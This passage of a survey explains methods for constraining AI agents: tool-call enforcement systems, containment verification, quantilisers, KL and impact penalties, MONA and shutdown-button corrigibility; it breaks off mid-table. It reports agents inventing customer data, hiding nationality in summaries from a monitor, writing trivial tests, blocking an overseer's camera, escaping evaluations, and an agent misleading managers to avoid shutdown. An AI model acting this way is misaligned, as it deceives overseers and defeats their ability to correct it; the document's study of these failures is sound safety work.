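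A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check the action it has chosen and replace it if it isn't permitted, if possible with the agent's next preference. The second kind works even for an agent that can't be retrained. However, an agent that trains with this kind of shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

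The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If a fault lets in 3 litres a second, which the model rules out, the tank can overflow. The construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield guarantees nothing after one occurs. An engineer can measure a water tank's flows and leave a margin. The hospital agent's model would have to cover patients and staff, and if it allows for too many of their possible actions, the winning region may be empty, in which case no shield exists.

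### Checking what a language-model agent asks its tools to do

Agents that run on large language models act mostly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "cancel booking 1042". A checker can parse these exactly, unlike ordinary prose. Rules about tool calls, like other rules about actions, also avoid much of the modelling problem. Several systems enforce such rules, but they differ in what they check and when.

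- AgentSpec checks actions as the agent is about to take them. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action. According to Dantas and colleagues, it prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and took milliseconds per rule.
- VeriGuard does its proving in advance. It generates a policy as program code, verifies that code before the agent starts work, and then uses it to monitor the agent's actions.
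- CaMeL controls where information may go. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, describe it as an interpreter (a program that runs other programs step by step) with control over information flow.

Some monitors warn instead of blocking. ProbGuard learns a probabilistic model from an agent's earlier runs and uses it to estimate the likelihood of a violation as the agent operates. Dantas and colleagues report that it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning in driving simulations without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 per cent while the agent completed 80 per cent of its tasks. ProbGuard needs records of earlier runs in the same domain, and its guarantees are only probabilistic.

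Agent-C has the most explicit guarantee of the systems that check tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces it to enforce rules about order, such as "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order". Agent-C records every tool call, with its inputs, output and the relevant database state. When the agent proposes a new call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true, then determines whether the record could still be extended into a complete run that obeys every rule. If the solver finds such an extension, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent has to generate a different one.

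In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had these rules in its instructions but still tried to issue the refund. With Agent-C, a database check showed that the payment methods did not match, so the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a human.

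If the agent finds no acceptable call within a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless error message in place of the action, and the agent continues. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record obeys the rules before a call, it also obeys them afterwards, and that every run that ends normally is compliant. The proof depends on the error message, because these guarantees would not hold if Agent-C eventually allowed an unacceptable call.

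Agent-C's test is weaker than a shield's for rules that require a later action. A shield permits an action only if the agent can still keep the rules whatever the environment does, while Agent-C permits it if at least one possible continuation keeps them. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens. Agent-C lets it open a file because it could close the file later, but nothing forces it to do so. If the agent stops before closing the file, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in an error. This difference mostly disappears for rules of the form "never" or "A before B", because they leave nothing for the agent to do later.

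The proof also assumes that no other process changes the database while Agent-C is checking it. In a hospital, dozens of people edit the same bookings, so a fact could change between the check and the action. The method depends on correct rules too, which is a weakness when a language model translates them from ordinary language.

Language models can also supply the facts that a solver uses. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to judge agents' recorded actions. The system reads structured data, such as prices, directly and has a language model answer simple questions about the rest. A solver then combines the answers. In the paper's example, a traveller has a budget of $800 and wants the hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives. The flight costs $450 and lands on 16 March, and the hotel costs $300 and starts on 15 March. The total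 of $750 is within budget, but the dates don't match, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The solver's logic is certain, but its verdict can still be wrong if the facts or the formula are wrong. The formula in this example requires the hotel booking to start on or after the arrival date, so a booking that starts a week late would pass. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement in accuracy of 16.6 per cent over using a language model alone as the judge. They measured accuracy as agreement with the majority verdict of three leading language models, so the result depends on those models' judgement.

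### Treating the AI as an oracle that may do anything

In AgentSpec and Agent-C, the proofs or rules concern the agent's actions, but bugs in the surrounding software could still let a forbidden action through. Moon and Varshney verify that software, the agentic framework, which receives the AI's requests and carries them out. Containment verification means proving that the framework produces only permitted effects, whatever the AI requests.

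The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represents the AI as a procedure with no code inside. The procedure's declaration specifies only that it returns a value of the type "action", so the proof must hold for every value of that type. An action might be "read this file" or "call this tool", with any file or tool filled in. The proof therefore covers a helpful AI, a confused one and one that is trying to cause harm. The verification of seL4 treats user programs in the same way.

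The theorem compares the framework with a simpler, abstract description of what a safe framework does. It has two premises.

1. The abstract description is safe. For every possible sequence of actions, every effect it produces obeys the policy.
2. The framework matches the description. They start in corresponding states. Whenever the framework takes a step, the description can take a corresponding step in response to the same action, with a corresponding effect. If the description's step obeys the policy, so does the framework's.

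It follows from these premises that, for every AI, every effect the framework produces obeys the policy. The proof starts from any run of the framework and uses the second premise to build the matching run of the description, one step at a time. The first premise guarantees that every step of the matching run obeys the policy, and the second implies that the framework's run does too. When the framework rejects an action, the model records an event with no effect, so the theorem covers what the framework does as well as what it logs.

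Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, with four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a designated folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. They believe theirs is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. Language models wrote the abstract description, the formal model of the framework and the proofs, and Dafny checked the proof for each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

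A language model that writes a specification after reading the code may just describe what the code does, bugs included. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code during the step that states the safety property. They also required the proof to fail if its main content was removed, and to fail if an error was deliberately added. They then tested letting the model see the code. For an agent that retrieves documents, the standard template had no field for the agent's important effects. The model left the nearest field empty, so the safety condition applied to nothing and was automatically true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the other checks passed. Moon and Varshney conclude that they must also test that each safety condition applies to something.

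Even with a good specification, the method cannot prevent some kinds of harm. The policy can refer to actions, their arguments, effects and the state of the system, but not to the meaning of what the AI writes. The hospital could prove that its agent sends letters only to patients on the waiting list, and at most one a week, but not that the letters are true. Moon and Varshney accept that truthfulness, deception and manipulation need other methods.

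The guarantee also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run any command", the framework can prove that the AI only runs commands, which is no protection. Permitted actions can also add up to something harmful. The hospital might allow each transfer in the plan that moved patients to an outside clinic soon after surgery. Moon and Varshney emphasise that a more capable AI cannot weaken the guarantee, which is true of the policy they prove, but a more capable AI can also do more with the actions that policy permits.

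### When effects bypass the interface

The theorem concerns effects in a formal model of the framework. It applies to the real world only if every effect the agent can have on the outside passes through the checked interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can reach the network by another route, the theorem does not cover what it does there. Bugs in the programming language's runtime, the operating system or the hardware could open such a route. Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

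This assumption may be hard to meet. In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached real systems from evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. These incidents do not contradict the theorem, because the isolation relied on auditing and testing rather than a proof. But they show that even leading developers can be wrong about which routes to the outside an agent has, and a proof about the framework would not reveal such a mistake.

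Moon and Varshney therefore recommend combining a verified framework with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on its computer. The sandbox limits the damage if something bypasses the framework. A verified kernel such as seL4 could also provide formal guarantees for some of the sandboxing, although the kernel's proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

### Does the agent still complete its task?

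Blocking every action an agent tries to take would prevent harm, but the agent would get no work done, so researchers measure the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The study ran 2,970 episodes with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

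In the simplest arrangement, the model's tool calls took effect immediately. In the others, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that could reject a call and explain why. One version of the verifier received the company's rules explicitly. After three rejections in a turn, the system let the last proposal through. A separate script then searched the records for three kinds of violation: acting before checking the customer's identity, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using invented data.

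The table compares the simplest arrangement with the verifier that had the rules. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
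| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe success stayed below 5 per cent in all but one of the twelve settings, even though the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant proposals. The arrangements with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax. Part of it comes from the planner, which enforcement doesn't need.

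Dantas and colleagues list the study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success, but the table does not support this. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, because the agents were poor at the tasks and rarely followed the rules, and it never fell when Sah and colleagues added a verifier with the rules.

Most violations in the simulated shop came from invented data. In one episode, a customer did not want to give personal details, so the agent made up a name and postcode. The shop accepted them, and the agent completed the task. Dantas and colleagues present such inventions as a way around blocked actions, but this agent ran without a verifier.

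The 94 per cent figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where the script found invented data in 93.7 per cent of the model's episodes. The verifier with the rules intervened in at most 157 of its 345 episodes there, so it must have missed many of the violations that the script counted. That is a weakness of this verifier, a language model of the same size as the agent it was checking, and does not show that blocking violations is useless.

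Letting an action through after three rejections would void any formal guarantee, but it hardly affected these results. It happened in only 28 episodes, and when Sah and colleagues counted these as failures, only one outcome changed. In each of the 28, the verifier gave the same reason for all three rejections, which suggests that the agent was stuck and more attempts would not have helped. Longer conversations barely helped GPT-OSS-20B with the shop tasks, but they did help GLM-4-9B with the airline tasks, where without a verifier it had completed 14.7 per cent by the tenth turn and 28.7 per cent by the thirtieth. The study is therefore good evidence that a small model often fails to recover after a rejection, but it did not test enforcement by a solver or a proof.

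Kamath and colleagues did test a solver on the same benchmark, and their results were much better. Each pair of figures gives the agent's result without enforcement, then with Agent-C.

| Model | Runs that follow the rules (%) | Tasks completed within the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 → 100 | 71.8 → 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 → 100 | 66.1 → 70.6 |

If the software works as described, the theorem implies the 100 per cent, so the second column is more informative. Enforcement made these agents slightly more useful, probably because they replaced rejected calls with permitted ones that moved the task forward. Agent-C also prevented all the harmful outcomes in 34 extra scenarios in which a user tried to get the agent to break the rules.

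These models are far more capable than the two in Sah and colleagues' study, which could explain much of the difference. A comparison in Kamath and colleagues' study partly addresses this, because it uses a single open model, Qwen3-32B, on the shop tasks. Without enforcement, the model completed 25.5 per cent of tasks within the rules. It completed 9.6 per cent with DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each action, 37.4 per cent with AgentSpec's explicit rules, and 53.3 per cent with Agent-C. These results suggest that an unreliable judge can make an agent less useful, while precise rules and a way to find permitted alternatives can make it more useful. But the developers were testing their own system, and nobody has independently replicated either study. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for both findings as very low.

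The two studies may also disagree about what counts as safe. In Kamath and colleagues' example, Agent-C checks that the agent has looked up a customer by email and that the order belongs to that customer. It accepts any email address that passes these tests, so an agent that guessed the right address would comply, even if the person in the conversation never supplied it. Sah and colleagues would count the guess as a violation. Their proposed program rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session. A solver could enforce this as one more rule about tool calls, but engineers would first have to add the customer's messages to the record it checks.

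## Can an agent be made to optimise less?

Runtime enforcement stops only the actions that somebody thought to forbid. The remaining gaps do more damage the harder the agent searches for plans that exploit them, so several methods limit that search. They leave the specification's flaws in place, but an agent that stays close to what trusted people do, or that has no reason to plan far ahead, should exploit those flaws less often.

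### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantiliser starts from a base distribution D, such as the probability that a human manager would choose each plan. It sorts the plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the plans' probabilities under D. With q = 1, it imitates the manager. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring plan that the manager might choose.

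Suppose a hospital's surgical managers could draw up any of 10,000 equally likely plans that meet its measured limit. The highest-scoring is plan C, which moves patients to an outside clinic so that their injuries stay out of the records. A maximiser always picks C, whereas a 0.01-quantiliser picks at random from the best 100 plans and so picks C 1 per cent of the time.

The general bound takes two steps.

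1. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Keeping only the best fraction q multiplies the remaining probabilities by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Let c(a) be the harm that the score leaves out, which is never negative. The quantiliser's expected harm is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. By step 1, this is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a)c(a), which is the base's expected harm.

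This bound holds even if c is unknown, which is very useful when nobody can define harm. Taylor also proved that no other strategy can do better with the same information. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, all the hidden harm might come from that action.

Suppose each action by a careful manager has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in ten thousand per action. Over 1,000 actions, which is one day's work for the hospital agent, its risk can reach 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a manager. To keep the quantiliser's risk below 1 per cent over a million actions, the manager's risk would have to be below one in ten billion per action.

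Repetition can also undermine the assumption about the base risk. If a disaster takes three particular steps in a row, and a manager takes each one 1 time in 100, managers cause the disaster once in a million attempts. But if each step is the best-scoring choice at the time, a 0.01-quantiliser that chooses step by step takes all three with certainty. The bound still holds, because after two such steps even a manager has a 1-in-100 chance of completing the disaster, and 100 times that is 1. However, the base risk was one in a million only in the situations that managers normally reach.

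An agent that quantilises over whole plans avoids this, and its risk from the three-step disaster is at most one in ten thousand. But it selects from the best 1 per cent only once instead of three times, so it improves less on the managers. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes by adding an unknown penalty to the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. It generalises a version for repeated choices that assumes the hidden harms are independent, which may not hold when harm builds up over several steps.

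### Which base distributions help

A quantiliser needs a base distribution in which serious harm is much rarer than q. If 1 per cent of managers' plans skip the checks before surgery, and those plans score best, a 0.01-quantiliser always skips the checks. Good plans also have to be fairly common, because a 0.01-quantiliser won't find a plan that a manager would think of once in a billion attempts. This limits how useful a quantiliser can be for problems that people have failed to solve.

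Choosing at random from everything an agent could do is not a safe substitute for human behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilisers with a uniform base distribution, among other decision rules. If most available outcomes involve keeping more options open, a uniform choice already favours them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a good base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Picking at random is fairly safe, even though nobody has inspected each apple. The paper then raises the harder question of where trusted distributions come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that doesn't need a trusted distribution. The agent visits every state, then settles in a random state among those with high observed reward, and it does well if few states have false rewards.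 But a hospital cannot let an agent visit every state, because some are fatal.

People's behaviour may also have benefits that the score omits. Managers might phone anxious patients, for example, and a quantiliser would tend to drop the calls because they take time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's bound to this case. If the hidden effects of the managers' actions average no worse than −k, and no action has a hidden benefit above c, then a q-quantiliser's true performance is at least

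its expected score − k/q − (1/q − 1)c.

With q = 0.01, the deductions are 100k and 99c, so small omissions can make the guarantee worthless. If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the best guarantee, and anything in between has a weaker one.

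Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks whose scores were deliberately poor measures of the real aim. In one, a hopping robot scored for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move forward. The optimisers exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. A 0.01-quantiliser also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilisers were networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

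A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler version, drawing N actions from the base and taking the best. Developers can do this with any language model by generating several answers and ranking them. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the base. Taking the best of 100 samples therefore has the same bound as a 0.01-quantiliser, and the same problem with repetition.

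### Penalising divergence from a trusted policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly use a different restraint, which is to penalise the model for departing from a base policy β. This is usually the model as it was before that training. The objective, in a form close to the one in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), is to maximise

E[r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …] − α KL(π‖β),

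where α sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖β), is the average of log(π(a)/β(a)) over the actions that π takes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

A quantiliser limits the ratio π(a)/β(a) for every action, while the KL penalty penalises only the average of its logarithm. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that both are special cases of one family of penalties. The two can allow very different probabilities of a rare catastrophe. A 0.01-quantiliser diverges from its base by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in ten thousand. Another policy with the same divergence of 4.6 nats could take that action 38 per cent of the time.

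The KL penalty excludes any action to which β gives zero probability, because the divergence becomes infinite if π ever takes it. If β were the behaviour of trusted people, this would exclude anything they would never do. But in practice β is a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the assurance is then lost. Limited data can't establish that a surgical manager would never forge a consent form, so the imitator might give forgery a probability of 1 in 10,000. An agent can then forge forms for a finite penalty, even though its divergence from the real managers is infinite.

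Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of how the managers behave and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any theory and some event E that has never happened, such as the first day with over 5,000 names on the waiting list. Another theory makes the same predictions until E happens, and after that predicts that the managers will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible.
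2. The second theory needs a program that is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe E, the reward and a method of searching for good policies. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. Both theories fit the data equally well, because E has not happened yet. No amount of past data can separate them.
4. Once E happens, the imitator gives a probability of roughly 2^−Δ to managers who maximise the reward from then on. An agent that does so pays a divergence of about Δ bits once, however long it continues.

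If E and the reward are simple to describe, Δ is small, so only a tight budget for the agent's whole lifetime would prevent this. More training data makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity grows extremely slowly.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy, from which the agent could diverge by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying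 silent added almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep giving empty replies in even that share of the training conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the imitator. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of transcript comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent or more so. Limiting the average divergence per token can therefore hide how much an agent has changed.

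The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, unhuman behaviour at a small penalty. It does not show that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also requires. A silent teacher is also far less serious than a catastrophe, and the ideal imitator is not a neural network.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every sufficiently plausible theory of the managers' behaviour, using the same rule that Bengio and colleagues use for theories of harm, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these theories assigns it. If the true theory is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the managers do, so a policy within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the managers. When the theories disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less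 than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. It asks less and less often in the long run. However, nobody knows a practical way to approximate this imitator.

### Penalising impact on the world

Impact penalties don't require a record of human behaviour. They charge the agent for changing the world compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one called relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach other states. If R(s; x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how readily the agent can get from state s to state x, and s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is the average over all x of

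max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a large penalty. Moving the vase incurs a small one, since the agent can move it back.

Alexander Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Designers choose n auxiliary reward functions, and Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on the i-th of them after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, a basic version of the reward is

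R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Suppose that by giving itself permission to edit every department's rota, the hospital agent would raise what it could achieve on one auxiliary goal from 50 to 80 and on another from 10 to 20. The average change is 20, so with λ = 1 the agent does this only if it adds more than 20 to the main reward. The formula uses absolute values, so gains count as well as losses. AUP therefore discourages an agent from acquiring power, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses.

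Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small gridworlds, where an agent moves around a board of squares. An AUP agent with randomly chosen auxiliary goals completed its tasks without the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. They then used SafeLife, a set of larger puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a careless agent destroys existing patterns of cells. Using just one random auxiliary goal avoided many of the side effects and reduced performance modestly. Encouragingly, nobody had to list the patterns worth preserving, but these worlds contain no people and no long chains of delayed effects.

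The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with two conveyor belts.

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent pays for changes that it did not cause. On the first belt, a dish of sushi travels towards a person who will eat it, and the agent takes the sushi off to keep the world as it was.
- If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, it has an incentive to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. On the second belt, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase. It then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks as it would have done anyway.
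- A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, as AUP does. The agent then has no reason to do either of these things.

The stepwise baseline also removes useful kinds of offsetting. If the hospital agent unlocks the drug store to fetch something, doing nothing afterwards leaves the store open, so locking it again counts as a further impact. An agent halfway through rearranging a ward's medicines has a similar problem, because doing nothing may be the most dangerous option.

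Harm can also accumulate over many small steps. If each action reduces what patients can achieve by 0.1 per cent, 1,000 actions leave them with only 37 per cent of it. Under AUP, the small penalties add up, so splitting the harm doesn't reduce the total penalty, provided that the auxiliary goals register the harm. But an ordinary reward can outweigh each small penalty, and nothing stops the agent when the total becomes large. Designers could set a fixed limit on the total, after which the agent would have to stop work. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent could also evade the penalty by building a second agent to act for it and then restricting its own abilities, so that its attainable rewards hardly change.

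### Training an agent to be short-sighted

Hiding harm often takes several steps, such as changing how the hospital defines an injury and later profiting from the new definition. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step for what it makes possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step i, training maximises only

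r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's judgement of each step. The overseer must not base this judgement on what the action actually led to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, unlike an ordinary agent, which has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. The theorem covers only the incentives from training, so a model that acquired long-term goals in some other way could still pursue them.

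They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

- Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write trivially easy tests followed by poor code. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
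- The same model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. The correct answers matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, which the monitor failed to notice. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
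- In a gridworld, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The approval did not have to be accurate. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it in the gridworld, they could still find a planning horizon that gave good performance without cheating, although heavy noise required a longer horizon than MONA's single step. Approval based on outcomes was much more harmful. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary, and the agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy.

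MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, which is difficult if one step is a whole treatment plan. The two tests with language models had only two steps per episode, and in the programming task the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. These tests are reasonable evidence that the incentive exists and that MONA removes it, but they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours.

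MONA's drawback is that agents don't learn good strategies that an overseer would fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have disapproved. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to allow superhuman performance in some cases, but less than ordinary training would. For current systems, they prefer better monitoring and don't recommend MONA. That advice dates from early 2025, and the later incidents in which agents broke out of their evaluations strengthen the case for accepting some loss of performance.

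### Asking for enough

A satisficing agent, which stops at any plan that meets a target, avoids the pressure towards extremes but has no reason to prefer an honest plan. MIRI raises the further objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to reach a target. A quantiliser should avoid this if its base distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. That was a natural assumption about people in 2015, but today's hospital managers might well hand a hard problem to an AI agent, so a base distribution drawn from their behaviour could include this kind of delegation.

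Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based agents, which aim for a stated expected result. Suppose the hospital asks for 1,000 operations, and the agent can choose between a schedule expected to deliver 1,200 and one expected to deliver 600. It picks the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which gives 1,000 on average. At each later step, it works out which results are still possible and adjusts its target so that the overall expectation stays the same. Usually many policies meet the target, so the agent can choose one that looks cautious by other standards.

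The guarantee covers only the measures in the target, and only on average. For example, an agent could treat 2,000 patients half the time and none the other half. Plan C might also meet the target, so the designers' extra standards of caution have to exclude it, and those standards have no comparable guarantee.

### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes | Over many steps |
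|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | Expected hidden harm, to 1/q times the base's | The base rarely does serious harm in any situation the agent reaches | The bound grows with every action |
| KL budget | Average departure from the base policy | The base is the trusted policy itself, not an imitator | A total budget holds, but one payment can change all later behaviour |
| Pessimistic imitator | Departure from the real demonstrators | The true theory is among those considered | A total budget holds, with high probability |
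| Impact penalty | Nothing strictly, since it only sets a price | The baseline and auxiliary goals register what matters | Impact can grow as long as the reward covers the price |
| MONA | Training incentives for multi-step cheating | The overseer judges each step without using outcomes | Holds for any number of steps, but does not bound harm |
| Aspirations | Expected totals of chosen measures | The measures and the world model are adequate | Holds for the whole task, on average |

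Designers can combine some of these methods. MONA is weakest against cheating within a single step, and a quantiliser limits how often an agent can pick a rare, harmful action at one step. MONA also removes the agent's incentive to plan harm that builds up over several steps, which is the quantiliser's weakness. A hospital could train its agent with MONA and then have it take the best of ten proposals at each step instead of the best of thousands. Each action could still be up to ten times as likely as it would be in a single proposal, though, and the agent would seldom do anything that its overseers couldn't follow.

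## Can an agent be designed to accept shutdown and correction?

An agent that optimises less can still do harm, so people need to be able to switch it off or change its objective. However, most objectives give an agent a reason to prevent both. If the hospital agent scores a point for every patient treated and its managers switch it off at noon, it scores nothing in the afternoon. Any action that makes a switch-off less likely and takes little time from treating patients therefore raises its expected score. This incentive requires only an objective and enough knowledge of the situation to take the switch into account, not a fear of death.

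An agent can also have a reason to resist correction. Suppose the managers notice that the agent scores points for striking patients off the list, and they want to replace its objective. The agent would do worse on its current objective after the change, so it has a reason to hide the problem.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems. As a small test case, they study an agent with a shutdown button. They look for a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score, that meets five requirements:

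1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal score, U_N.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has a reason to keep its shutdown button from being pressed. They reject the simpler approach of adding penalties for lying or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have that reason and would look for the nearest strategy that isn't penalized.

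### Compensating the agent for being switched off

In one model, the agent acts, somebody either presses a shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. Its score is U_N if nobody presses the button and a separate shutdown score, U_S, if somebody does.

Suppose an agent at a hospital scores 100 for a normal day. If its managers press the shutdown button, it scores 0 for shutting down and −1,000 for carrying on. The chance of a press is 20 per cent, so if the agent does not interfere, its expected score is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. It could instead mislead the managers, which would reduce the chance of a press to 1 per cent but take effort that lowers the score for a normal day to 99. Its expected score would then be 0.99 × 99, or about 98, so it misleads them. Raising the score for shutting down to 200 creates the opposite problem, in which the agent would give up points to get itself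 switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction term to the shutdown score. If a is the agent's first action, the term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

This makes the two branches equally valuable. If the agent leaves the button alone, f = 100 − 0, and both branches are worth 100. If it misleads the managers, both are worth 99. The probability of a press no longer matters, so the agent has no reason to lose a point by misleading them. It still shuts down after a press, because f is the same whatever it does next, and shutting down yields 0 + 100 while refusing yields −1,000 + 100.

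Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not sacrifice anything, however small, to change the probability that somebody presses the shutdown button. Until somebody presses the button, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will.

That certainty is also the method's main weakness. Suppose the agent is writing a helper program to manage the operating theatres, and making the helper obey the button lowers the agent's score by 0.01 points.

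| Helper | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Corrected score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
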